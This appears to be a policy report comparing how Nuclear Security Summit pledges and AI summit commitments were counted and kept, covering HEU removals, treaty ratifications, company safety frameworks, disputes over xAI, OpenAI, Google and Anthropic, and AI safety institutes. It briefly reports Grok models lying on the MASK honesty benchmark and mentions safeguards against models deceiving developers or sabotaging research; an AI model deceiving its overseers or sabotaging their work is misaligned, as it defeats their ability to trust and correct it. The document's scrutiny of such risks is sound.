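Counts of the first summit's house gifts differ, even though governments presented them at a single two-day meeting. The Arms Control Association counts 67 measures from 30 countries and says about 80% were complete before the Seoul summit. Cann and colleagues count 60, with more than 90% complete by Seoul.

The two sources may disagree only about which pledges to count, not about how well governments performed. Eighty percent of 67 is about 54, and so is 90% of 60. Both counts could describe roughly the same 54 finished pledges, with the later one merging or dropping some of the unfinished ones. Neither source explains the difference. Taking seven unfinished pledges off the list is enough to raise the success rate by ten points, even if governments do no more work. Drafters could prevent this by numbering the pledges on the day leaders make them.

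The organizers later said that 95% of the 2010 pledges had been completed as of 2014, and on the Nuclear Security Summit website they credited that figure to "research organizations that track Summit commitments". Those organizations had little to go on except what governments told them. Cann and colleagues say they drew mainly on national progress reports. An official claim that cites an independent count may therefore still rest on what governments reported about themselves.

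Across the first three summits, the White House counted more than 260 commitments, over three-quarters of which were complete. The lower rate is to be expected because governments had had less time to carry out the later commitments.

### Counting ratifications

Ratification of the Amendment is the summits' best-documented result, because the treaty specifies how to count it. Under Article 20 of the original convention, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026), an amendment enters into force on the thirtieth day after two-thirds of the parties have deposited their ratifications. Nicaragua deposited the 102nd on April 8, 2016, and the Amendment entered into force on May 8. Since 102 ratifications were just enough to reach two-thirds, the convention must have had 152 or 153 parties.

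The number of ratifications the Amendment needed rose during the campaign, by two for every three states that joined the original convention. Once in force, the Amendment bound only the states that had ratified it, and any state can leave the convention by giving 180 days' written notice.

Leaders in Seoul had aimed for entry into force by the end of 2014, so it was about sixteen months late. The United States was partly responsible. Davenport points out that it promised at its own 2010 summit to ratify but didn't finish until July 2015.

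Cann and colleagues count 26 new ratifications by summit participants since April 2010, while the White House counts "over 80" by all countries since 2009. At least three more participants (Azerbaijan, New Zealand and Pakistan) ratified in the weeks before the last summit, too late for Cann and colleagues to include. Even with those three added, around fifty of the ratifications in the White House count came from countries that never attended a summit. The White House number is the right one for judging how far the treaty has spread, and the smaller one is better for judging whether participants did what their leaders had promised.

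Neither number measures how well nuclear material is protected. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* notes that the Amendment provides only high-level goals, while the IAEA's more detailed recommendations are not binding. A government can therefore ratify the Amendment and still write weak regulations. Article 14 requires parties to inform the IAEA of the laws that put the treaty into effect, which other parties can then read, but it doesn't provide for inspections.

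### How much material that was

The United States announced at the 2016 summit that it had held 586 metric tons of HEU in September 2013, counting both military and civilian stocks. The 1,500 kilograms is about a quarter of one percent of that one country's stock, and Obama's 3.8 tons is less than one percent. The White House estimated the worldwide stock of HEU and separated plutonium at about 2,000 metric tons. Superville and Lederman (2016), in *World leaders urge action against terrorism at Nuclear Security Summit*, noted that the global stock was still in the thousands of metric tons after six years of summits.

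The summits also removed much less HEU than the United States diluted on its own. According to the White House, the country downblended 24 metric tons of surplus HEU from its weapons program between 2010 and early 2014, although Cann and colleagues put its domestic downblending at 13 metric tons.

The removals look much larger when converted into bombs. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU, so 1,500 kilograms of HEU would be 54 significant quantities at 90% enrichment and 12 at 20%, the lower limit for HEU. Dividing the full 1,500 kilograms by 25 gives 60, which is too high because HEU is not all uranium-235. Any plutonium would raise the count, because 8 kilograms is enough for a significant quantity. If all 1,500 kilograms had been plutonium, the total would be more than 180. Cann and colleagues don't give the mix, so "dozens of bombs' worth" is about as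 precise as anyone can be.

The two comparisons lead to different conclusions because the amount of uranium a thief needs doesn't depend on how much the world has. Suppose one country keeps 30 kilograms of HEU at a university reactor and another keeps 500 metric tons in heavily guarded weapons plants. Shipping out the 30 kilograms reduces the combined stock by less than one part in ten thousand, but it halves the number of countries where a thief could try. If the university was also the easier target, the shipment removes more than half of the danger.

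Converting the total into a number of bombs is also flawed, because it adds up small stocks as if someone could steal them all together. A more useful measure would be the number of sites that once held enough material for a bomb and no longer do, but none of the published totals include this number.

The summits covered only civilian material, so they also left out about 83% of the world's weapons-usable stock, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative's estimate. An unnamed European official told Davenport that the civilian efforts were "just a drop in the bucket" compared with military stocks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed a joint statement in which countries with military stocks would describe how they protect them, but several refused to sign even that. The United States and Britain did publish some information of their own.

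Military sites are not always secure, which makes their omission harder to excuse. In 2014 the White House itself mentioned "security issues" at Y-12, an HEU site in Tennessee. But 53 governments would probably not have come to a summit that asked some of them to open their weapons programs, and the summits did get uranium out of Ukraine with a smaller agenda. The exclusion was a reasonable compromise, but it means that "all vulnerable nuclear material", the goal Obama set in Prague, does not describe what the summits covered.

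### How much credit the summits deserve

Governments had planned many of the removals before 2010, and the White House admitted in a fact sheet that the summits did not deserve all the credit. After the final summit, it issued a version that dropped this admission and kept only the claim that some of the progress depended on the "forcing effect" of such meetings.

The evidence that the summits pushed states to act is largely about timing. Ukraine's last train left the day before the Seoul summit. Japan pledged in 2014 to clear the Fast Critical Assembly, the largest removal of the whole process, and finished by the 2016 summit. The late ratifications by Azerbaijan, New Zealand and Pakistan fit the same pattern. Until January 2016, Pakistan was the only participant that had taken no action on either nuclear security treaty.

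A cluster of good news just before a summit can mislead, because governments may have either hurried to give their president something to announce or held back results that were nearly ready. The rate over the whole period is a better test, and it can be estimated for the Amended Convention. Eighteen participants ratified in the roughly five years between the Amendment's adoption in 2005 and the first summit, a little under four a year. Another 26 ratified in the next five years and nine months, about four and a half a year.

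That is a small increase. A defender of the summits could fairly answer that the willing countries had ratified first, so the rate should have fallen. The summits do better when measured against the countries that had yet to ratify, since 18 of 53 ratified before the summits and 26 of the remaining 35 ratified during them. The summits may or may not explain the fifty or so ratifications from countries outside them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative credits summit countries with seeking out the last few ratifications that the treaty needed, but other countries may have ratified for their own reasons.

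Fewer countries gave up their weapons-usable material after the summit deadlines stopped. By Davenport's count, ten did so in six years of summits. Only two have done so since 2016, according to Neakrase, and even those two may have been completing summit pledges, because Poland and Indonesia had both promised at or before the last summit to finish that year. But the easy cases had gone by then. Nine of the countries that remain have nuclear weapons, and a leaders' meeting was never going to persuade them to give up all their material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also found that progress had already slowed in the two years before the last summit, when the deadline was still in place.

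The summits seem mostly to have brought forward removals that would have happened anyway, in some cases by years. Earlier removal is worth a good deal because HEU could be stolen for as long as it stays in a weakly guarded building. Ukraine would probably have sent its uranium to Russia eventually, but the transfer would have been much harder to arrange after 2014.

### Communiqués, training centers and progress reports

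Most of what the nuclear summits produced was harder to count than uranium. These outputs are fairly compared with the statements, institutions and voluntary reports of the AI summits. Comparing AI declarations with uranium shipments alone would make the nuclear summits look better than they were.

The communiqués are the weakest of the summits' results. The Nuclear Threat Initiative complains that, on plutonium, leaders never went beyond encouraging states to keep their stocks "to the minimum level", consistent with national requirements. A country could double its stock and still comply if it decided that its requirements had doubled. The last summit added five action plans, for the United Nations, the IAEA, the police organization INTERPOL and two groups of governments, but participants agreed to carry them out only voluntarily.

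Gift baskets were more specific but hard to count. The Arms Control Association lists 13 in 2012, 14 in 2014 and 21 in 2016. The total of 48 overstates the number of separate promises, because more than half of those in 2014 updated earlier ones. Some also committed countries to very little. According to Davenport's summary of one from 2016, 24 countries led by South Korea pledged to "consider" developing certain emergency capabilities.

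Training centers are the closest nuclear counterpart to AI safety institutes, but their number is uncertain. The White House counted 15 states that had opened one since 2009. Cann and colleagues write of "dozens" of new centers in their summary and of centers in "more than a dozen countries" a few pages later. Both can be right if some countries opened several, but the term "center" is also used loosely. Algeria set up a dedicated center, while Argentina added nuclear security to an existing course on radiation safety.

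Whether the training changes how staff behave depends partly on the rules at their workplace. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026) reports that insiders have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage, yet only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material require employees to report suspicious behavior. Elsewhere, a guard trained to recognize a suspicious colleague may have no duty to report one. Twelve of the 50 require annual cybersecurity assessments.

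Belgium shows how little a list of activities can reveal. Cann and colleagues credit it with domestic workshops on insider threats, a new cybersecurity center and an IAEA review of its security. In 2014 someone sabotaged the Doel nuclear power plant, shutting down a reactor and causing roughly €30 million in damage. After seven years, investigators concluded that an insider was responsible but could not find enough evidence to charge anybody. Because the list has no dates, readers can't tell whether the workshops came before the sabotage or after it, perhaps in response.

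Every participant except Egypt submitted at least one progress report in 2012 or 2014, but the reports had similar faults. They had no common template, so Cann and colleagues had to devise their own categories and use verb tenses to separate finished work ("established" a register) from work in progress ("establishing" a register). The reports got longer and clearer between the two summits, and governments that had treated almost everything about nuclear security as secret began to describe some of it in public.

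At the last summit, 17 countries led by the Netherlands endorsed a standard template, which would have been far more useful in 2010. Cann and colleagues contrast the summits with the 2015 Paris climate conference, which also relied on voluntary national pledges but built a detailed system of monitoring and reporting into the agreement.

The IAEA's expert review visits came closest to an outside check. More than 20 countries requested them during the summit years. An official from an Asian country told Davenport that the summits had turned the visits from something for states with security problems into "an accepted best practice". Outsiders can confirm that a visit took place, but they usually can't see what the experts found, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative has urged countries to publish the results with the sensitive parts removed.

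### What lasted after 2016

The physical results have lasted best. A country that has shipped out its HEU would need a new supplier or an enrichment plant to replace it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in 2026. Davenport gave the same number for April 2016, but two countries have cleared out their material since then, so the two sources probably use slightly different rules. On either count, the number has hardly changed in ten years.

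The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026) finds that the global stock of HEU is still shrinking slowly, although several countries are adding to theirs. Stocks of separated plutonium are growing faster, mainly in countries that reprocess spent fuel. The summits' soft wording on plutonium may have had no effect on this growth, but it did not prevent it.

Security practices improved during the summits and have since slipped. In the 2023 index, the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*. In the 2026 edition, Russia and the United States, which together hold 79% of the material, both declined steeply. Russia has suspended cooperation and is producing more material. The United States, which started the summits, had the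 largest fall between editions of any country to date, mainly because its nuclear regulator became less independent. Twelve other countries have kept improving.

The index's scores rely on public information, so they capture laws, memberships and official policies better than how alert the guards are. The Nuclear Threat Initiative changes the criteria with each edition, but it also rescores earlier editions to keep comparisons consistent. A fall in score caused by a regulator's loss of independence signals a risk to future security, but it doesn't show that uranium has become easier to steal.

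The bodies that governments created or chose to continue the work have done worse than the treaty. About 40 countries set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group in 2016 so that senior officials would keep meeting. According to Neakrase, it struggled to hold their attention and went dormant during the pandemic. The United States and Russia founded the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in 2006, and it had one of the five action plans. It grew to 89 countries, then paused after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, 63 of the countries in the index belong to its successor, but Russia, China and India do not.

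The IAEA's nuclear security conferences were the other forum meant to continue the summits' work. At the 2024 conference, governments failed for the first time to agree on a ministerial declaration. More than 70 countries supported a statement by the conference's co-presidents, which the IAEA circulated, and at least 25 countries endorsed each of two new joint statements on nuclear energy and security. Some gift baskets also survive as IAEA circulars. Belgium and the United States still lead work on insider threats under one of them, and their 2024 symposium drew participants from more than 50 countries. Neakrase judges that most of the other baskets have stagnated.

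The Amended Convention has held up better, partly because its rules don't depend on any leader's interest. Article 16 required a review conference five years after entry into force. The parties met in 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and still agreed on a final document. Further conferences must be at least five years apart, and a majority of parties must request each one. A majority has requested the next, which is due in 2027. Forty-seven countries have yet to ratify the Amended Convention, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative's count.

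## How to check whether companies kept their promise to publish safety frameworks

The AI summits' most checkable promise came from companies. In May 2024, sixteen AI developers promised the hosts of the Seoul summit that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Outsiders therefore knew which companies to check, what each should publish and by when, which is more than they knew about many nuclear house gifts.

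A company could break this promise by publishing nothing, which anyone can discover, or by publishing a document that leaves out what the company promised to include. It could also publish a good document and then ignore it.

### What the companies signed

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agrees to assess the severe risks of its most advanced models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agrees to set thresholds at which it would consider those risks intolerable unless reduced. It must explain which mitigations will keep risks below the thresholds, such as changing how a model behaves or protecting it from theft, and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. If no mitigation is enough, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system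 at all".

The companies choose their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise while tolerating very different dangers. The text requires that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify by whom.

The companies also kept some discretion. They may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit, although they should still share it with trusted actors. They may change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. The rules cover only frontier AI, which the text defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company with less capable models could argue that it has nothing to report.

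### Does the document exist?

METR, a nonprofit that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a public list of the companies that signed and what each has published. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on February 7, 2025, days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of signatories to twenty. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published frameworks and six companies that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The twelve do not include IBM, which had summarized its existing AI governance practices, or Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

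| Signatories | Date | Framework | Something less | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | December 2025 | 12 (60%) | 2 | 6 |
| Original 16 | December 2025 | 10 (62.5%) | 2 | 4 |
| Original 16 | Mid-March 2025 | 9 (56%), plus xAI's draft | 2 | 4 |

The late joiners barely changed the rate, because Magic and Nvidia published frameworks while 01.AI and MiniMax did not. A generous count that included IBM's and Samsung's documents would be fourteen of twenty companies, or 70%.

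The March figures give the best estimate of how many companies met the Paris deadline. About a month after the summit, METR listed the same twelve frameworks but marked xAI's as a draft. Any framework published by the summit should have been on that list, so at most nine of the original sixteen companies published a finished framework on time. The xAI draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies. xAI published a more complete version in August 2025, six months late.

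The count seems not to have changed since then. In June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine leading AI companies. The Index does not cover the other four companies that had published nothing. The total at the end of 2026 is still twelve of twenty, unless one of those four has published since December 2025 or IBM or Samsung has gone further.

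A count of signatories also leaves out Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed and have published no framework, so they can't lower the score. Counting the nine companies in the Index instead gives five frameworks out of nine, which is a slightly worse result but probably a more useful one for a reader who cares about the most capable models.

### Does it contain what the company promised?

Shortly after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. Mistral had published nothing, but the group also counted Meta, which had a framework, so its test was stricter than checking whether a document existed.

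A reader can repeat part of that test with METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

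Only six of the twenty signatories (30%) have all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That is half as many as published a framework. The number rises to nine (45%) if a condition for halting either development or deployment is enough. The Seoul phrase "develop or deploy" could just about be read that way, but a company that goes on training a model it considers intolerably dangerous is hardly keeping the promise.

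Even these numbers make the frameworks look stronger than they are, because METR records whether an element is present, not how strong it is. For example, METR counts all three of the following as conditions for halting deployment. Microsoft plainly commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate. Google DeepMind instead gives examples of when it will accept a risk, such as when its security is at least as good as the security around other models with similar capabilities, however weak that may be. Naver writes that "in theory" there may be cases in which a company should not deploy a system.

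Most companies describe their thresholds in words. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Two experts with the same test results could disagree about whether the assistance is meaningful. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which anyone can compare with a limit. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young, which is a reasonable argument because a benchmark may measure the wrong thing. But the Seoul commitments require that it be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. If only the company can make that assessment, it hasn't met the requirement in a way that helps outsiders.

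The Future of Life Institute reached similar conclusions with newer evidence. It asked seven outside experts to grade the nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using information available up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The reviewers complained that few thresholds are quantitative and that it's often unclear who can stop a release. At OpenAI, leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. xAI has no advisory, audit or oversight body, so the reviewers consider its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

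The grades have weaknesses too. Z.ai and Alibaba have not published frameworks, but each received a D− for them, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. Reviewers weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also has strong views. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said in the press release that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But the institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so readers who distrust the grades can check it themselves.

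Its most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). All four companies are among the six that had every element in METR's comparison, so a checklist can confirm that a company has a halting condition without showing that the condition used to be stricter.

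### Does the company follow it?

The evidence on whether companies kept this promise comes mostly from the companies themselves. The Index lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented", and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress two years after the Seoul summit. Anthropic's rating comes from its own answers to a survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true.

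In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies against an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. They built a detailed rubric from the commitments and applied it to what the companies had publicly disclosed about their behavior. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%.

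The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average score of 17%. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. Because the scores depend on disclosure, a company could have excellent security and still score zero if it never described it.

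METR found that eleven of the twelve frameworks include measures to protect model weights. The two studies cover different promises and partly different companies, but the contrast suggests that companies promise security much more readily than they give evidence of it. Some secrecy is reasonable, as it was for the 32 unnamed nuclear buildings, but Wang and colleagues argue that companies should volunteer information that others can verify about how they meet their commitments.

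There is better evidence when a company publishes a specific rule and then releases a model that seems to break it. Since August 2025, xAI, OpenAI and Google have each faced such an accusation, and Anthropic has faced criticism for rewriting its rule. These disputes don't reliably show which companies are the most careless, because outsiders can't catch a company that, like Mistral, hasn't released a framework to check it against.

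### xAI and the honesty threshold

xAI's rule was the easiest to check. In its Risk Management Framework, the criterion for deploying a system was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a benchmark that measures how often a model lies. xAI published this rule in August 2025. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, which had a MASK score of 71.9%, Gallagher reports.

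xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. The rule has no exception for coding models. Gallagher adds that deception may be more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks than in one that only talks. xAI could make a better argument from its own introduction, which describes the thresholds as ones that it "may utilize". But if xAI is free to ignore its thresholds, it has not made the commitment it signed in Seoul.

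A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied in 49% of the test, just within the limit, so xAI complied with its own rule when it released the model.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Midas Project alleged that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides.

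OpenAI defended itself in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy, but acknowledged that it lacked a robust test for it and was relying on substitutes.

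Some evidence in the same document suggests otherwise. OpenAI staff wrote that the model's results in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". U.S. government testers found that it was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Persistence at one kind of task may fall short of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy, but without a proper test the company couldn't show whether the model had reached that level.

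Several outside readers, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, found the original wording clear. The Midas Project makes the stronger objection that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. When a company reinterprets a rule in the same document that reports the apparent breach, outsiders can't tell whether the clarification is honest or just convenient. Nolan quotes a spokesperson as saying that the model had completed OpenAI's "full testing and governance process" and that the company was confident it had complied with the law. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

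### Google and the Deep Think update

Google's dispute is about when an update is big enough to need new tests. The company promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

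The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

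The case against Google is weaker than the case against xAI. A higher score on reasoning puzzles doesn't show that a model is better at anything dangerous, and some of the gain may come from longer reasoning rather than a new model. Google also says it tested the update, but for at least a week outsiders had no evidence of this beyond Google's own statement. A drafter could prevent this kind of argument by replacing "material increase" with a gain of a stated size on a named set of tests, and by requiring the company to publish the results on the day of release.

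### Anthropic and the pause commitment

Anthropic openly changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Gallagher judged to be the strongest safety commitment any leading AI company had made. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would pause the training of a model that needed stricter security until that security was in place. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds. Anthropic now promises instead to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do, according to the Future of Life Institute.

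Two senior people at Anthropic explained the change. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic found that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to accept a commercially devastating slowdown while its competitors kept building. He didn't believe the company had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure, but he considered the pressure real. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME magazine that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

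Karnofsky argues that a rule that makes an honest test result extremely damaging to a company gives the tester a reason to find a different result, especially when the company does its own testing. Kaplan argues that if the most cautious developer stops and the others continue, the world may be no safer. Both arguments are serious, but they apply to almost any burdensome promise that a company makes alone, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made this one. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

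It is debatable whether the change broke the Seoul commitment. Anthropic promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds, and its policy no longer contains an unconditional version of that promise. But the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain themselves in public, so it makes a retreat visible but doesn't prevent one. Anthropic's leaders did explain the change publicly.

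The Future of Life Institute's reviewers still gave Anthropic the highest grade for its framework, citing its detailed definitions, risk tiers and provisions for outside review, but one also said the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws without human guidance, but outsiders can't tell how far the policy influenced that decision.

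By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support for a pause. All three made this conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms that others can verify. If they mean it, a joint promise negotiated at a summit could achieve something that separate company policies can't.

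### What the law added

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made part of the Seoul promise compulsory. Large AI developers must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They may not make misleading statements about their compliance. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, which gives legal force to the Seoul rule on explaining changes. New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish and follow frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days under the California law and within 72 hours under New York's.

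The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached, and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. This condition is closer to the Seoul promise to halt than anything in SB 53. Signatories must also assess their own adherence to their framework, normally once a year, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

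Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. The Code requires a company to publish a summary of its framework only where that is necessary to assess or reduce a risk, so Mistral may have given the AI Office a framework that the public has never seen.

Companies still decide most of what their frameworks contain. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds but doesn't set any or require a pause. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, summed up the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Gallagher identifies three gaps in the laws: they set few minimum standards, provide no independent check that a company followed its framework, and don't stop the company from weakening the framework later. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million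 per violation, which is very little for a company like OpenAI, valued at $730 billion in early 2026.

Making promises enforceable may encourage companies to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, which had endorsed the law, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher says this framework is much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has risk tiers but no binding mitigations. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic could remove the pause commitment from it without changing the compliance framework.

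The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength, because AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules but objects to leaving them to the companies. In American financial accounting, a private board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

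For now, employees may be the best source of evidence about whether a company follows its framework. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation or a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. Of the companies in the Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and those auditors could eventually add to what employees report.

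### How much of this the Seoul summit caused

Companies were already publishing frameworks before the Seoul summit. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its version history of the frameworks dates Anthropic's first policy to September of that year. OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its own in December. The UK government had also encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. When it announced the Seoul commitments, the government acknowledged the earlier frameworks by writing that companies would publish theirs "where they have not done so already".

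The Paris deadline nevertheless seems to have had an effect. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. Its March 2025 edition covered twelve, and the number was the same nine months later. The nuclear summits also produced clusters of results around their deadlines. Companies that missed the Paris deadline had no later date to meet, and the commitments included no penalty for lateness.

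Companies that never signed provide a rough comparison. The Index covers nine companies. Five of the seven signatories have published a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories has. Nine companies are too few to prove much, and those that signed were probably already more willing to publish.

Since 2025, legislation has probably influenced the frameworks more than the Seoul summit has. The Future of Life Institute links the latest updates by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to upcoming legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. But lawmakers based those requirements on documents that companies were already publishing. The summit helped spread the practice from a few developers to twelve, which may have made it easier to require frameworks by law. Nobody has shown, however, that lawmakers would have acted differently without the summit.

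## How to check what safety institutes and evaluation agreements produced

Outsiders depend mostly on what a company tells them to know whether it follows its safety framework. A safety institute could reduce that dependence because its own staff test the models. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes around the Bletchley Park summit, and other governments followed. Five leading developers now let the U.S. government test their models before release. Anyone can confirm that the institutes exist and that companies have signed agreements with them, but it is much harder to learn what the tests showed or whether a developer changed a model because of them.

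### Budgets and powers

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up, with £100 million of initial funding, some months before Bletchley Park. It is now called the AI Security Institute and is a directorate of the science ministry, so ministers can reorganize it fairly easily. It has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it depends on the companies' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. The institute isn't asking for more authority over developers. Its staff write in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they want to contribute expertise, not mandate requirements.

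The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The safety institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. That would put the British budget at about $80 million, although most of the leading developers are American.

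The network of institutes promised in Seoul began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain and the European Commission. Kenya was a member although it had not signed the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy had signed but were not included. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the network's launch announcement when they write that ten countries besides Britain have similar organizations, but the founding list contains only eight. Membership also doesn't require an institute, since Australia was a founding member and announced its own a year later. As with the nuclear training centers, the number of institutes depends on what qualifies as one.

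The summits deserve more credit for the network than for the first two institutes. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety two days before the Bletchley Park summit, and Britain already had its taskforce, so both governments might well have built testing bodies without the summits. The network came directly from the statement that governments signed in Seoul.

### New names and new instructions

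All three bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

| Original name | Later names |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (Britain, 2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| AI Safety Institute (United States, 2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (by October 2026) |
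| International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

An institute may keep doing the same work after it is renamed. When Britain renamed its institute, ministers said it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime and would not deal with bias or free speech. The institute had already been testing models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, and it continued to.

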